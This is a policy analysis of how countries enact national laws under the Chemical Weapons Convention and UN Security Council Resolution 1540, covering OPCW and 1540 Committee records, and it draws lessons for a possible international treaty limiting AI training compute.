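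None of the seven measures on the list covers whether a national law binds soldiers, government scientists and the politicians who instruct them. A country can therefore have full coverage on the OPCW's record even if its law exempts its own officials. Sims had warned about this gap ten years earlier and wanted every national law to bind these people. Campaigners won such a clause in section 37 of the British Act after a public consultation in 1995, and Australia and Canada already had similar ones. A similar record for an AI treaty would need to show whether each country's law binds its officials, because a military laboratory might carry out the training run that other governments fear most.

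### Coverage by measure

In July 2025, at least 20 countries could prosecute someone for making a chemical weapon but lacked another part of the minimum law, such as rules on import and export reports. That month, 153 states parties reported that they had fully enacted the treaty's ban on chemical weapons, and 150 reported full penalties for violating it. For the separate rules on scheduled chemicals, 140 reported full enactment and 139 reported full penalties.

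The table gives the number of states that reported full coverage of some other measures.

| Measure | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a chemical weapon | 123 | 148 |
| Definition of the permitted purposes | 96 | 139 |
| Reports on imports and exports of Schedule 1 chemicals | 103 | 136 |
| Penal law applies to nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| Licensing of Schedule 1 facilities (additional) | 93 | 114 |
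| Access and other powers for inspectors (additional) | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information (additional) | 94 | 127 |

The smallest gain was in laws that cover what a state's nationals do abroad. The number of states with such laws rose by only ten in twelve years. Another nine states had partial provisions in 2025, and 52 had reported none. This weakens the treaty because if a chemist from one of those 52 countries works on a weapon in a country with no penal law on chemical weapons, both governments may be unable to charge the chemist with a chemical weapons offence.

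Nine more countries define a chemical weapon than define the permitted purposes, though the treaty's general purpose criterion depends on both definitions. A court with only the first must work out for itself where lawful use ends. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because in some countries a general clause gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. In other countries, the offence is one article in a long penal code that has no room for definitions, and OPCW staff have to decide whether the law is good enough.

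Not all of the 75 states without full access powers for inspectors are in breach, since the OPCW expects these measures only from states with chemical weapons or declarable plants. That seems reasonable for routine inspections, but a team sent on a challenge inspection to a country that has declared nothing might find that no domestic law lets it in. An AI treaty should include inspectors' access in the minimum list of measures for every member, because a company can build a large data centre within a couple of years in a country that had none when it joined.

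### Coverage by region

The OPCW uses the UN's regional groups, in which "Western European and other" includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The last column shows how many states had put the 2020 changes to Schedule 1 into effect.

| Region | States parties | All initial measures | Some | None reported | Schedule 1 changes in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
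| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Western European and other | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

Africa has 27 of the 63 countries with incomplete laws and 16 of the 27 countries with no reported law. Five countries with no reported law have belonged to the treaty since its first day in 1997: Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea. Syria and Libya, which both had chemical weapons programmes when they joined, also have no reported law.

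Most countries with large chemical industries have full coverage, including China, India, Germany, Japan and the United States. The countries without full coverage therefore account for a much smaller share of the world's chemical production than of its governments. These gaps matter more for smuggling, because a dealer can choose to operate in a country with weak laws even if the country makes no chemicals.

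For AI, the countries with large chip clusters would matter most at first, and there are far fewer than 193 of them. But a small country such as Iceland, one of the three Western countries with only partial coverage, could still matter. Iceland has little chemical industry, so few people there have reason to care about the gaps in its chemical weapons law, but its cheap electricity attracts data centres. If its parliament gave an AI treaty the same low priority, developers could rent computing power there while the law was still incomplete.

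### The slow update of Schedule 1

In November 2019 the member states approved the first changes to the list of Schedule 1 chemicals. They were responding to the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in England, according to Wikipedia's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The Director-General notified every member on 10 December, and the changes took effect for all of them 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, without any country having to ratify them.

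National law changed much more slowly. By 31 July 2025, more than five years later, the OPCW recorded the changes as in effect in 82 states parties, or 43 per cent. Another 12 had begun the process. The remaining 99, including all 27 countries with no reported law, had either not acted or not told the OPCW what they had done.

All 23 countries in Eastern Europe have full coverage of the initial measures, yet only 12 had put the changes to the treaty into effect, so weak ministries in poor countries do not explain all of the gaps. Worldwide, at least 48 countries that met the minimum standard had not put the changes into effect. A government can pass a complete law, receive the OPCW's best rating and then fail to update the law when the treaty changes.

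Much depends on how the law refers to the schedules. OPCW staff found at least four methods:

- The law itself reproduces the schedules in an annex.
- Regulations or administrative directives reproduce them.
- A national control list, for chemicals or for goods with both civilian and military uses, includes the scheduled chemicals.
- The law refers directly to the schedules in the treaty.

Changing an annex to a statute is usually the slowest method, because it normally takes another vote in parliament. Britain avoids this by letting a minister amend the statutory list by order. A ministry can generally change regulations or a control list on its own, though officials still have to remember to do it. A control list may apply only to export licences, in which case updating it would not restrict domestic production.

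Direct reference can be the fastest method, and the OPCW's 82 countries include some where the changes took effect automatically. But this happens only if the country's courts read the reference as meaning the current schedules. If they read it as meaning the schedules on the day parliament voted, the law stays out of date without anyone noticing. Some constitutions also make it difficult for parliament to let an international body change the scope of a crime, since citizens must be able to find out what the law forbids.

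The added chemicals remain banned as weapons during the delay, because the general purpose criterion does not depend on the schedules. However, the stricter Schedule 1 controls may not apply to them. In a country with an old list, a laboratory might make one of the added chemicals for research without needing a licence or having to report it, even though the government would still have to submit a declaration to the OPCW.

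A compute limit on its own would have no such fallback, so a run that exceeded the treaty's new limit but stayed under the old national one would be lawful under national law. The delay would also be longer relative to the pace of change. Suppose the members of an AI treaty revised the limit every two years, and national laws followed at the speed of the Schedule 1 changes. Five years after the first revision, fewer than half of the members would have put it into effect, and the treaty would have changed twice more. National laws could probably keep up only by referring directly to the treaty's current limit, so negotiators would do well to require this in the treaty itself.

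### How the OPCW collects its figures

The OPCW's record depends on what governments report. On 17 March 2025 its staff sent every state party two tables to fill in, one for the initial measures and one for the additional measures. They received 136 replies, the second-highest number ever, compared with 53 in 2014. Staff checked the answers against earlier ones, asked about inconsistencies, and placed each country in one of the three categories.

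If a government does not reply, OPCW staff generally leave its earlier rating unchanged. Only 9 of the 27 countries with no reported law answered in 2025, so the OPCW has the least information on the countries that most need its help. Equatorial Guinea last sent an update in 2007, Haiti in 2016 and Benin in 2017, but the record still lists all three as drafting a law.

Some ratings of full coverage rest on equally old information. Kiribati and Niue last sent updates in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012, all before the criteria for full coverage were set in 2013. Their laws may well be sound, but the governments have not confirmed this since the criteria changed.

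The OPCW reports that several governments still lack an overview of their own legislation on the treaty, and that ministries may pass a relevant measure without telling the National Authority. In 2025 some governments described their laws as less complete than they had in earlier years, and some of them corrected their answers when OPCW staff asked why. The OPCW partly blames poor record-keeping. Its online reporting system, which began in 2020, helps because officials can see what their predecessors wrote, but only 40 per cent of the replies in 2025 came through it.

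In 2013 the OPCW recorded 177 states as having a control regime for initial declarations by industry, although only 142 had reported any implementing law. By 2025 the first figure had fallen to 159. The drop probably reflects a change in counting, since 18 parliaments are unlikely to have repealed their rules. The early count probably included countries that had sent in a declaration without having a law that required companies to supply the data.

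The record may understate the laws of a country that reported none but has a general penal code covering much of the ban, and overstate those of a country that assessed its own coverage generously. OPCW lawyers can check this only if they have the text of the laws. 159 states parties had supplied some or all of their texts, so the lawyers had none for at least seven of the 166 countries with a reported law. The categories also cover only written law, so a country that has never inspected a company or trained a prosecutor gets the same rating as one with the same laws that does both.

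An AI treaty could improve on this fairly easily by requiring each member to deposit the full text of its law and by letting a rating expire after, say, three years unless the government confirmed it. The number of countries rated as having full coverage would probably fall at first, but other governments would have a better idea of which countries to worry about.

### The pace since 2013

The number of states with full coverage rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, an average of about 1.9 a year. At that rate, the last of the remaining 63 states would reach full coverage around 2058, 61 years after the treaty took effect.

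This is an illustration, not a forecast, partly because the result depends on how one measures progress. Syria, Myanmar, Angola and Palestine joined the treaty after the 2013 count, and none of them has full coverage. The number of states with incomplete laws therefore fell only from 82 to 63, or by about 1.6 a year. At that rate, it would take 40 years for every member to have complete laws.

There is also no reason to expect a steady rate. The number of countries recorded as having adequate laws rose from 42 in early 2003 to 107 in 2013, or by more than six a year, although the criteria changed in between, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The increase fits the expectation that countries with capable ministries and a reason to care would act early, and that the remaining ones would be harder cases.

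However, 59 of the 63 had told the OPCW about a draft law, so the wait could be considerably shorter if many of them passed their laws within a few years. Some of those drafts are weak evidence that a law is coming. Several governments told the OPCW that theirs had stalled for years, and the 59 include the Gambia, Niger and Somalia, which had given up on their earlier drafts and planned to start again.

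Recent gains are small enough for a change in record-keeping to affect them. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the number of countries with full coverage rose by only two between 2024 and 2025. The two appear to be the Philippines and Samoa. OPCW staff changed both ratings after reviewing new submissions and what they knew of each country's laws, but did not mention a new statute in either. The Marshall Islands in September 2025 is a clearer gain, because its parliament passed a law.

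### Why governments have not legislated

The OPCW gives several reasons why national laws are missing or partial, without saying how many countries each applies to. In some countries, other problems are more urgent. In others, an election brings in new ministers, and officials have to explain the treaty again. Ministries may disagree about a bill or not know about it. Where staff change often and files are poor, nobody follows up. A few governments say they have no one with the expertise to write the law.

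Low priority is probably the most important of these. Burundi is one of the poorest countries in the world and Nauru one of the smallest, yet both have full coverage. Iceland, San Marino and Andorra could easily afford a lawyer, and the OPCW says their difficulty is giving the law priority. For a government with no chemical industry and no recent chemical attack, the bill takes up parliamentary time and brings no obvious benefit at home. It mainly benefits other countries, which gain a partner that can prosecute or extradite.

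Countries with no AI developers would take the same attitude to an AI treaty. Lack of expertise would be a bigger obstacle than it is for chemicals, because a bill on training compute needs drafters who understand both criminal law and data centres, and few small countries employ anyone who does.

### The help on offer

The OPCW's main service is reviewing draft laws. Its staff compare each clause with the treaty and send back comments. The OPCW says they reviewed drafts from Namibia, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uzbekistan between February 2025 and February 2026. The Netherlands and Uzbekistan already had full coverage, so the service is also useful to countries revising an existing law.

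Namibia, for example, received several kinds of help in April 2025. It submitted its draft law and received written comments. On 28 and 29 April, 53 delegates from 23 states attended a conference in the Namibian capital, Windhoek, for African countries with incomplete laws. The next day, OPCW staff and Namibian officials reviewed the comments together and checked the draft for gaps and contradictions. They agreed on next steps, including a revised text.

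At the Windhoek conference, delegates role-played prosecuting chemical weapons offences and practised answering people who think their country does not need an implementing law. This training was sensible if low priority is the main obstacle to passing these laws, since officials who already have a draft may need arguments to persuade the cabinet more than legal advice. A similar conference in Sri Lanka in December 2025 drew 28 delegates from 14 Asian states, and the OPCW planned one for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

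Under its Influential Visitors Programme, the OPCW invites senior politicians to The Hague from countries that are close to passing a law. In July 2025 the Marshall Islands sent a delegation that included three members of parliament. They met OPCW staff for three days, cleared up their remaining questions about the bill and presented a timetable for passing it. Parliament passed the law two months later, 21 years after the country joined the treaty. The law may have passed because of the visit, but the OPCW chooses countries that are already close to passing one, so some of them would have done so anyway.

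The OPCW also pairs experienced National Authorities with ones that need help, and the two send officials to visit each other. It has paired India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala.

Walsh and colleagues, of the non-governmental organisations VERTIC and AFRICSIS, argue that sustained help designed for each country is the best way to speed up the passage of national laws. They also ask member states to pay groups like their own for this work, so they are not neutral. Still, the number of governments that have a draft but no law supports at least part of their argument. Model laws are easy to find, but many countries seem to lack someone who will keep working on the bill through several changes of minister.

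The OPCW's help has limits. Its staff generally review legislation only when a government asks, and they cannot put a bill on a parliament's agenda. Only 37 of the 63 states with incomplete laws attended the two regional conferences. Papua New Guinea, a member since 1997, had not started drafting a law by July 2025.

### No penalty for having no law

The Conference has "urged" its members to report and "encouraged" them to accept help, but it has not punished any for failing to legislate. When the Conference suspended Syria's vote in 2021, Syria had gone more than seven years without reporting an implementing law, but the suspension was for chemical attacks and undeclared weapons.

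Sims thought that inadequate laws could expose a state to charges of non-compliance. But he acknowledged that his seven recommendations to the 2003 review conference were all exhortations, which was realistic given what such conferences do. Article VII has no deadline, so a government with a draft law can always say it is making progress. Any serious penalty would also need wide support. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to decide a matter of substance, and the 63 countries with incomplete laws make up almost a third of the membership.

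There is also a good argument against penalties. Many of these countries have few officials working on the treaty, and taking away their votes would not give them someone to draft a law or the parliamentary time to pass it. It could also lead some governments to stop answering the OPCW's letters, which would make its record less complete. A penalty would be easier to justify against a country that has the staff and money but has never tried to pass a law, though the OPCW's three categories do not separate such countries from those that lack the means.

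An AI treaty could avoid most of this by requiring each state to deposit its statute together with its ratification. Existing members would sell the state advanced chips only after independent lawyers had confirmed that the statute met the minimum. Governments that wanted chips would then have a reason to pass the statute promptly, and members would not have to vote to punish them afterwards. The treaty would start more slowly, however. Under such a rule, the United States could not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, eighteen months later than it did.

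## Resolution 1540: a duty to legislate imposed by the Security Council

On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which imposed a duty to legislate separate from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The duty applied at once to all 191 countries then in the UN, including those that had never joined the Convention and those that had joined but passed no law. Only the Council's fifteen members voted on the resolution, and no national parliament had to ratify it.

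### From a speech to a unanimous vote

Until 2001, governments worried mainly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons spreading from one state to another. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve agent in 1995, but private groups reached the international agenda only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Governments had to consider private sellers as well as terrorist buyers after learning in 2003 that a network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had been supplying sensitive nuclear technology.

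The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention were thinking of states, and amending those treaties could have taken years. Groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, could change their guidelines quickly, but each group had at most forty members and the guidelines were not legally binding.

On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would make proliferation a crime everywhere. According to Arms Control Today, American officials spent nearly three months drafting it, another three persuading the other permanent members (China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom), and a final month persuading the ten elected members. They wanted a vote before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency in May.

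Countries outside the Council complained that a small group was writing laws for everyone else. Six governments, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for an open meeting, and the Council held one on 22 April. Representatives of more than 50 states discussed the draft (RFE/RL, 2004), and the chair asked each to speak for no more than four minutes.

The sponsors revised the draft three times. They added disarmament to the preamble, made clear that no state had to join a treaty, and extended the monitoring committee's term from six months to two years. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that the open meeting had changed very little and that the real negotiations took place in private. Six days later the Council, including Pakistan, voted 15 to 0 for the resolution (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004).

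### How Chapter VII binds a state that signed no treaty

The Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, which every member accepted when it joined. Under Article 24, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. Under Article 39, in Chapter VII, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists and decide how to respond. It can use measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions, under Article 41, or armed force under Article 42. If a duty under the Charter conflicts with a duty under another treaty, Article 103 gives the Charter priority.

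A state therefore consents once, in general terms, to decisions that the Council may take decades later. To use this power in Resolution 1540, the Council first declared that the spread of these weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The binding paragraphs are the first five numbered ones, which each begin with "Decides". In most of the others the Council only "calls upon" states to act or "recognizes" that something would be useful. Pakistan had asked the sponsors to group the five together so that nobody would mistake the rest for obligations.

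Brazil and Algeria argued in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that Article 25 was enough to make the resolution binding and that the Council did not need to invoke Chapter VII. They and others worried about invoking it because Chapter VII also covers military action. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq the year before and cited earlier Council resolutions as their authority. Cuba feared that a powerful state might treat the new resolution as permission to attack a country it suspected.

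Britain replied that any enforcement would require a new decision by the Council. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agreed, because the Council authorizes force explicitly, often with the phrase "all necessary means", and Resolution 1540 contains no such authorization. The United States had also wanted authority to stop and seize suspect cargoes in transit, but China had the reference removed. Paragraph 10 only calls for cooperation against trafficking, within existing international law.

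### The five binding paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Ahlström reads this as covering money, goods and technology as well as the weapons.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The paragraph mentions terrorism as a particular concern, but the ban applies whatever the motive, so it includes dealers motivated only by profit.

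Article VII of the CWC requires "penal" legislation, but paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not use that word, so a government could claim that a ban backed by fines or the loss of a licence is enough. That reading would be weak for weapons of this kind, and the Council's committee has looked for laws that both prohibit and penalize the conduct. The paragraph also lacks an equivalent of the CWC's rule on nationals abroad, so a state can comply with its wording and still be unable to charge a citizen who works on a weapon in another country.

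Paragraph 3 is the longest and the most expensive to carry out. States must account for, secure and physically protect the weapons and related materials, and police their borders against trafficking and brokering. They must control exports, including goods that only pass through or are transshipped in the country, and the financing and transport behind such trade. They must also check who the end users are and punish violations of export law with "appropriate criminal or civil penalties". Ahlström thought many developing countries could find all this totally unrealistic for lack of resources. The Council invited, but did not require, richer states to help those that asked.

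In paragraph 4 the Council created a committee of all its members to report on what states had done. The paragraph "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months, which is formally only a request, whereas Article VII of the CWC obliges each member to inform the OPCW of its measures. Council decisions would normally prevail over existing treaties, but in paragraph 5 the Council decided that nothing in the resolution should conflict with states' rights and duties under the CWC, the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention, or alter the OPCW's responsibilities.

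The resolution is precise about which acts states must prohibit and which stages of trade they must control, but much less precise about how they must do so. It uses the words "appropriate effective" five times in paragraphs 2 and 3 without giving a test for either quality. The Council did not define a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, set a minimum sentence or name the office that should be responsible. Switzerland complained before the vote that the standard for national laws was unclear. Ahlström concluded that each state would essentially judge its own laws, and noted that the Council had published no drafting record to help interpret the text.

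The resolution sets no deadline for the laws either. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, argued in APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* that, technically, no state could therefore be in breach, however long it waited. That seems too generous to a government that has done nothing for twenty years after being ordered to "adopt and enforce" laws. But he is right that other states cannot name a date when the failure began.

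Some of this vagueness was needed to win agreement. India declared that it would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction, and Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures. Pakistan later said that the wording of paragraph 2 had reassured it that the Council was not prescribing specific laws. Yet many of the same governments complained that the terms were unclear. The sponsors could hardly satisfy both complaints, since a more exact text would have dictated more of each country's law.

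### Controls on materials without a list

The vagueness is most harmful in paragraph 3, because customs officers need to know which goods to stop. A footnote defines "related materials" as items that could be used for the weapons and that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". It does not specify which treaties, arrangements or countries' lists count.

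Asada criticized each part of the definition. Among the treaties, only the CWC has a list. The "arrangements" are presumably the exporters' groups, but most countries do not belong to them, and Pakistan had already told the Council that the lists of such "closed regimes" could not bind non-members. National lists exist only in countries that already control their exports. Countries without export controls most need guidance, but the definition gives them almost none outside the chemical field.

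Even for chemicals, it can be unclear what a government must control. The isopropanol that Belgian companies shipped to Syria is not on the CWC's schedules, so a government that read the definition narrowly and had no list of its own could have decided it did not have to control the solvent.

South Africa had warned of this problem before the vote. It expected many conflicting lists, and pointed out that hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics hold materials with both civilian and military uses. Better lists would not address its other concern, that a terrorist group would buy through a front company. Officials would then need other governments to share intelligence about the real buyer.

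The Council could still fix the definition. For its 2006 sanctions on North Korea, it reproduced the exporters' lists in its own documents. Asada suggested a short new resolution that would refer to those lists and make them binding under Resolution 1540. An order about AI chips would need its own list from the start, because it would have no equivalent of the CWC's schedules to rely on.

### May the Council legislate for the world?

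Before 2001, the Council used Chapter VII to respond to particular situations, such as a war or one country's weapons programme. After the September 11 attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed general duties on all states to fight terrorism. Resolution 1540 was the second such resolution. It applied to a form of behaviour anywhere in the world and had no end date.

Several governments said in April 2004 that the Council had no such power. Iran, Indonesia and Egypt argued that the Charter makes the Council a guardian of peace, not a legislature. Nepal's representative, at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), urged the Council not to become "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Pakistan added that the danger might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39.

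Other states objected to the Security Council making law. The Council has fifteen members, and five of them can veto its substantive decisions. India feared that Council legislation would upset the balance with the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Mexico worried about the precedent for other new subjects on the world's agenda, which could now include AI.

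A middle group of states disliked the Council legislating but accepted it this once. Switzerland said the Council should legislate only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need, and that the rules should be provisional. South Korea, Jordan and Liechtenstein took similar positions. Algeria said the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but voted for the resolution because no treaty dealt with the threat. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, hoped states would later negotiate a treaty on the subject.

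The sponsors' main argument was urgency. Britain argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority, and Singapore, which was not a sponsor, agreed that treaty talks could take years while terrorists went on plotting. Russia said the Council had both the right and the duty to act. France said the resolution fell short of legislation because the Council set the goals and each state chose its own penalties and regulations. Spain, another sponsor, said openly that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community".

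Legal scholars also disagree. Ahlström found nothing in the Charter that made the resolution clearly unlawful. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" without requiring a particular crisis, and the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. He also cited the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which upheld the Council's power to create it. That precedent gives limited support, because the tribunal dealt with one conflict.

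On the other side, Ahlström cites lawyers such as Happold, who hold that the Council may use Chapter VII only for a specific situation. Frowein and Krisch object instead that the Charter gives the Council and the General Assembly only advisory roles in the general regulation of armaments, so a binding rule on weapons for all countries may exceed the Council's powers. The International Court of Justice has also held that states are bound only by the limits on armaments that they have accepted. This objection is weaker against paragraph 2, which restricts private people and leaves national arsenals alone, than it would be against a resolution ordering states to disarm.

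It is unclear whether any court could settle the matter. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst thought that states must treat the resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and rules otherwise. In their view, the practical test is whether states accept and implement it. By April 2006, 129 of the 191 UN members had sent the committee a report. The Council reaffirmed the resolution in 2009, in a text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Council's defenders have the better case on the wording of Article 39, and states' later conduct has strengthened it. The complaint about representation is harder to answer because it would remain even if every court found the Council's action lawful.

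After voting for the resolution, Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that it "cannot legislate for the world".

### Why governments' own weapons fall outside the ban

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. An ordinary company therefore becomes a non-state actor if it ships a chemical weapon without government approval. A scientist who builds nuclear warheads for the American or Chinese government does not meet this definition, so the ban in paragraph 2 does not apply to that work.

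The Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Any of them could have vetoed a draft that restricted their arsenals. Pakistan observed that the Council could not enforce disarmament duties against members who could veto the attempt. South Africa complained that the draft ignored the danger from states, and Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted the binding part of the resolution to cover disarmament too. These three countries got only two mentions of disarmament in the preamble, which creates no obligations.

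Spain answered that no wording in this resolution would make nuclear powers disarm faster, and Britain said adding too many subjects would risk deadlock. Both were probably right about the negotiations. The narrow scope also suited nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Pakistan stressed that it would not accept inspections of its nuclear facilities, and it could vote for a text that did not require any.

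Britain's ambassador insisted that the duties bind permanent members like everyone else, and all five must indeed have laws against private weapons-making. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst also note that paragraph 3 is not limited to non-state actors, so governments must account for and guard their own stocks. But governments may still keep and enlarge those stocks unless a treaty forbids it.

If an AI resolution copied this definition, a government could exempt its leading developer by licensing it to train any model, because the company would then be acting under lawful authority.

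### A Council order compared with a negotiated treaty

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each state chooses whether to join | Every UN member, through the Charter |
| Time to adopt | About a decade of intensive talks, then more than four years before entry into force | Seven months from Bush's speech, binding at once |
| States covered in 2004 | 164 | 191 |
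| Weapons covered | Chemical | Nuclear, chemical and biological, and their means of delivery |
| Whose weapons it bans | Those of governments, companies and individuals | Those of non-state actors |
| Detail | Definitions, three schedules, reporting thresholds | Three definitions in a footnote, no list |
| Verification | Declarations, and inspections by the OPCW | States' own reports to a committee |
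| Response to a violation | Members can suspend a state's rights or go to the Security Council | Nothing specified; the Council would need a new decision |

The Council created the duty in only seven months, but each country still had to draft and pass its own laws, as under the CWC. The problems that delay chemical weapons bills, such as low priority and a shortage of drafters, also apply to laws required by the Council. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may also be less committed to it. New Zealand warned before the vote that the resolution would fail without the support and acceptance of other members.

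The resolution extended the duty to legislate on chemical weapons to only about thirty more countries, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which still have not joined the CWC. It made a larger difference for biological and nuclear weapons, whose treaties regulate private conduct much less than the CWC does, and for missiles and drones specially designed to carry any of the three types of weapon.

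A state can withdraw from the CWC by giving 90 days' notice, but Resolution 1540 has no withdrawal provision. The Council initially gave the resolution's committee only two years, but it set no expiry date for states' duties. Repealing them would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The veto makes such an order difficult to adopt and even harder to remove, so a badly chosen definition could remain in force indefinitely.

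The resolution is weakest on verification. Unlike the OPCW, the Council's committee has no inspectors. It works by consensus among all fifteen Council members, so any one of them can block a finding against itself or an ally. The resolution states no penalty for a state that ignores it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst thought the committee could at least draw public attention to such a state, and that any further step would depend on the will of the Council.

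## The 1540 Committee's record of what states have enacted

The Security Council has repeatedly extended the 1540 Committee's original two-year mandate. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 most recently extended it until 30 November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports the committee's work. The resolution also requires two comprehensive reviews of what states have done, one before December 2027 and one before the Council next renews the mandate. In a statement to UN members, the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) listed earlier comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and annual reviews since 2012.

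The Group of Experts, which has up to nine specialists, does most of the committee's detailed work. The UN Secretary-General appoints the experts after consulting the committee's members. Luiz Carlos de Faria, the group's coordinator since January 2026, is a retired Brazilian naval engineer who once managed part of the OPCW's inspectorate and worked as a nuclear safeguards inspector.

### From a national report to a matrix

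A government first sends the committee a report on the laws and controls it has adopted or plans to adopt. The experts sort this information into a matrix, a table with a row for each measure the resolution requires and separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They add official information from elsewhere, including what the government has told other international organizations. The government then comments on the draft. Once both sides agree on the contents, the committee approves the matrix and publishes it with the government's consent.

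The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* gives the four possible entries for a cell:

- "X" means that the state has taken a relevant step, or has cited a specific law or official practice as evidence of one.
- "?" means that the measures cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- "NA" means that the state has specified, in a legally binding instrument, that it does not have the materials or facilities in question.
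- A blank means that the committee has too little information to enter an X or a question mark.

Much of the underlying information is old. In a background paper for its 2016 review, the 1540 Committee (2016) counted 427 reports from 176 states, 331 of them from 2008 or earlier. Sixty-one states had reported only once. When the experts revised all 193 matrices between 2014 and 2016, they increasingly had to find the information themselves. As recently as April 2026, Liberian officials at a workshop discussed revising a report that their government had last submitted in 2013.

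In April 2016, 17 states had never reported, 13 of them African. By March 2022, a first report from Mozambique had brought the number of reporting states to 185, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*. The number was unchanged four years later, and the committee had written to the remaining eight governments again in September 2025. Reports are only requested, so these states have broken no binding rule, but their matrices rest entirely on what the experts can find elsewhere.

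### What an X proves

Bhutan's matrix, on the United Nations website, shows why a reader has to check the law cited for each X. The row on manufacturing weapons has an X for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the first source cited for all three is the country's constitution of 18 July 2008. A constitution can make ratified treaties part of national law, but it is unlikely to set a prison term for making nerve agent. The matrix has separate columns for penalties, so a reader would have to check those columns and read the laws cited there before concluding that a Bhutanese court could convict anyone.

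A blank is just as hard to interpret. In an older matrix on the United Nations website, for a member of the Southern African Development Community, the row on manufacture is blank for all three types of weapon. The country may have had no law on manufacture, or had one that nobody reported.

The committee warns that an X does not mean a state has fully met the obligation. In 2016 it counted 161 states with a legal framework against making chemical weapons. Nine years later the OPCW, which asks whether a state has fully enacted the treaty's ban, counted only 153. The committee's lower standard probably explains why its earlier count is higher. The two organizations have slightly different memberships, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

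A state may also fail to apply a complete law. While the experts were revising the matrices, Belgian customs was letting unlicensed isopropanol through to Syria. Belgium's licence rule, licensing authorities, penalties and border checks could each justify an X in the matrix, so a reader could not have learned about the shipments from it.

The enforcement columns do not solve this problem, because they mainly record which penalties the law allows. The committee describes the matrices as a reference tool for arranging help and says they are not for measuring compliance. A record of AI laws could serve the same purpose and still include a few facts about how the laws are used, such as when officials last refused a licence or inspected a data centre.

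### Which measures are missing

The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) counts 30,632 recorded measures out of a possible 64,076, or 48 per cent. The share was 51 per cent for nuclear weapons, 50 per cent for chemical weapons and 42 per cent for biological weapons. The total had grown by about 7 per cent since 2011.

The 48 per cent figure probably makes the situation look worse than it was. Dividing 64,076 by the 193 UN members gives exactly 332 measures for each, so the committee seems to have expected the same number from a country with dozens of nuclear plants as from a country with none. Unless the committee counted an NA as a measure, a small island state could pass every law it needed and still score low.

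States have done best on the bans themselves, though even here biological weapons lag. Only 116 states had a specific ban on private possession of a biological weapon in 2016. Controls on materials and exports are weaker. The background paper gives these figures for the number of states with each type of control in 2011 and 2016:

| Measure | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163 → 178 | 166 → 179 | 167 → 176 |
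| Export control law | 116 → 137 | 124 → 130 | 113 → 103 |
| List of controlled goods | 79 → 94 | 85 → 108 | 72 → 77 |

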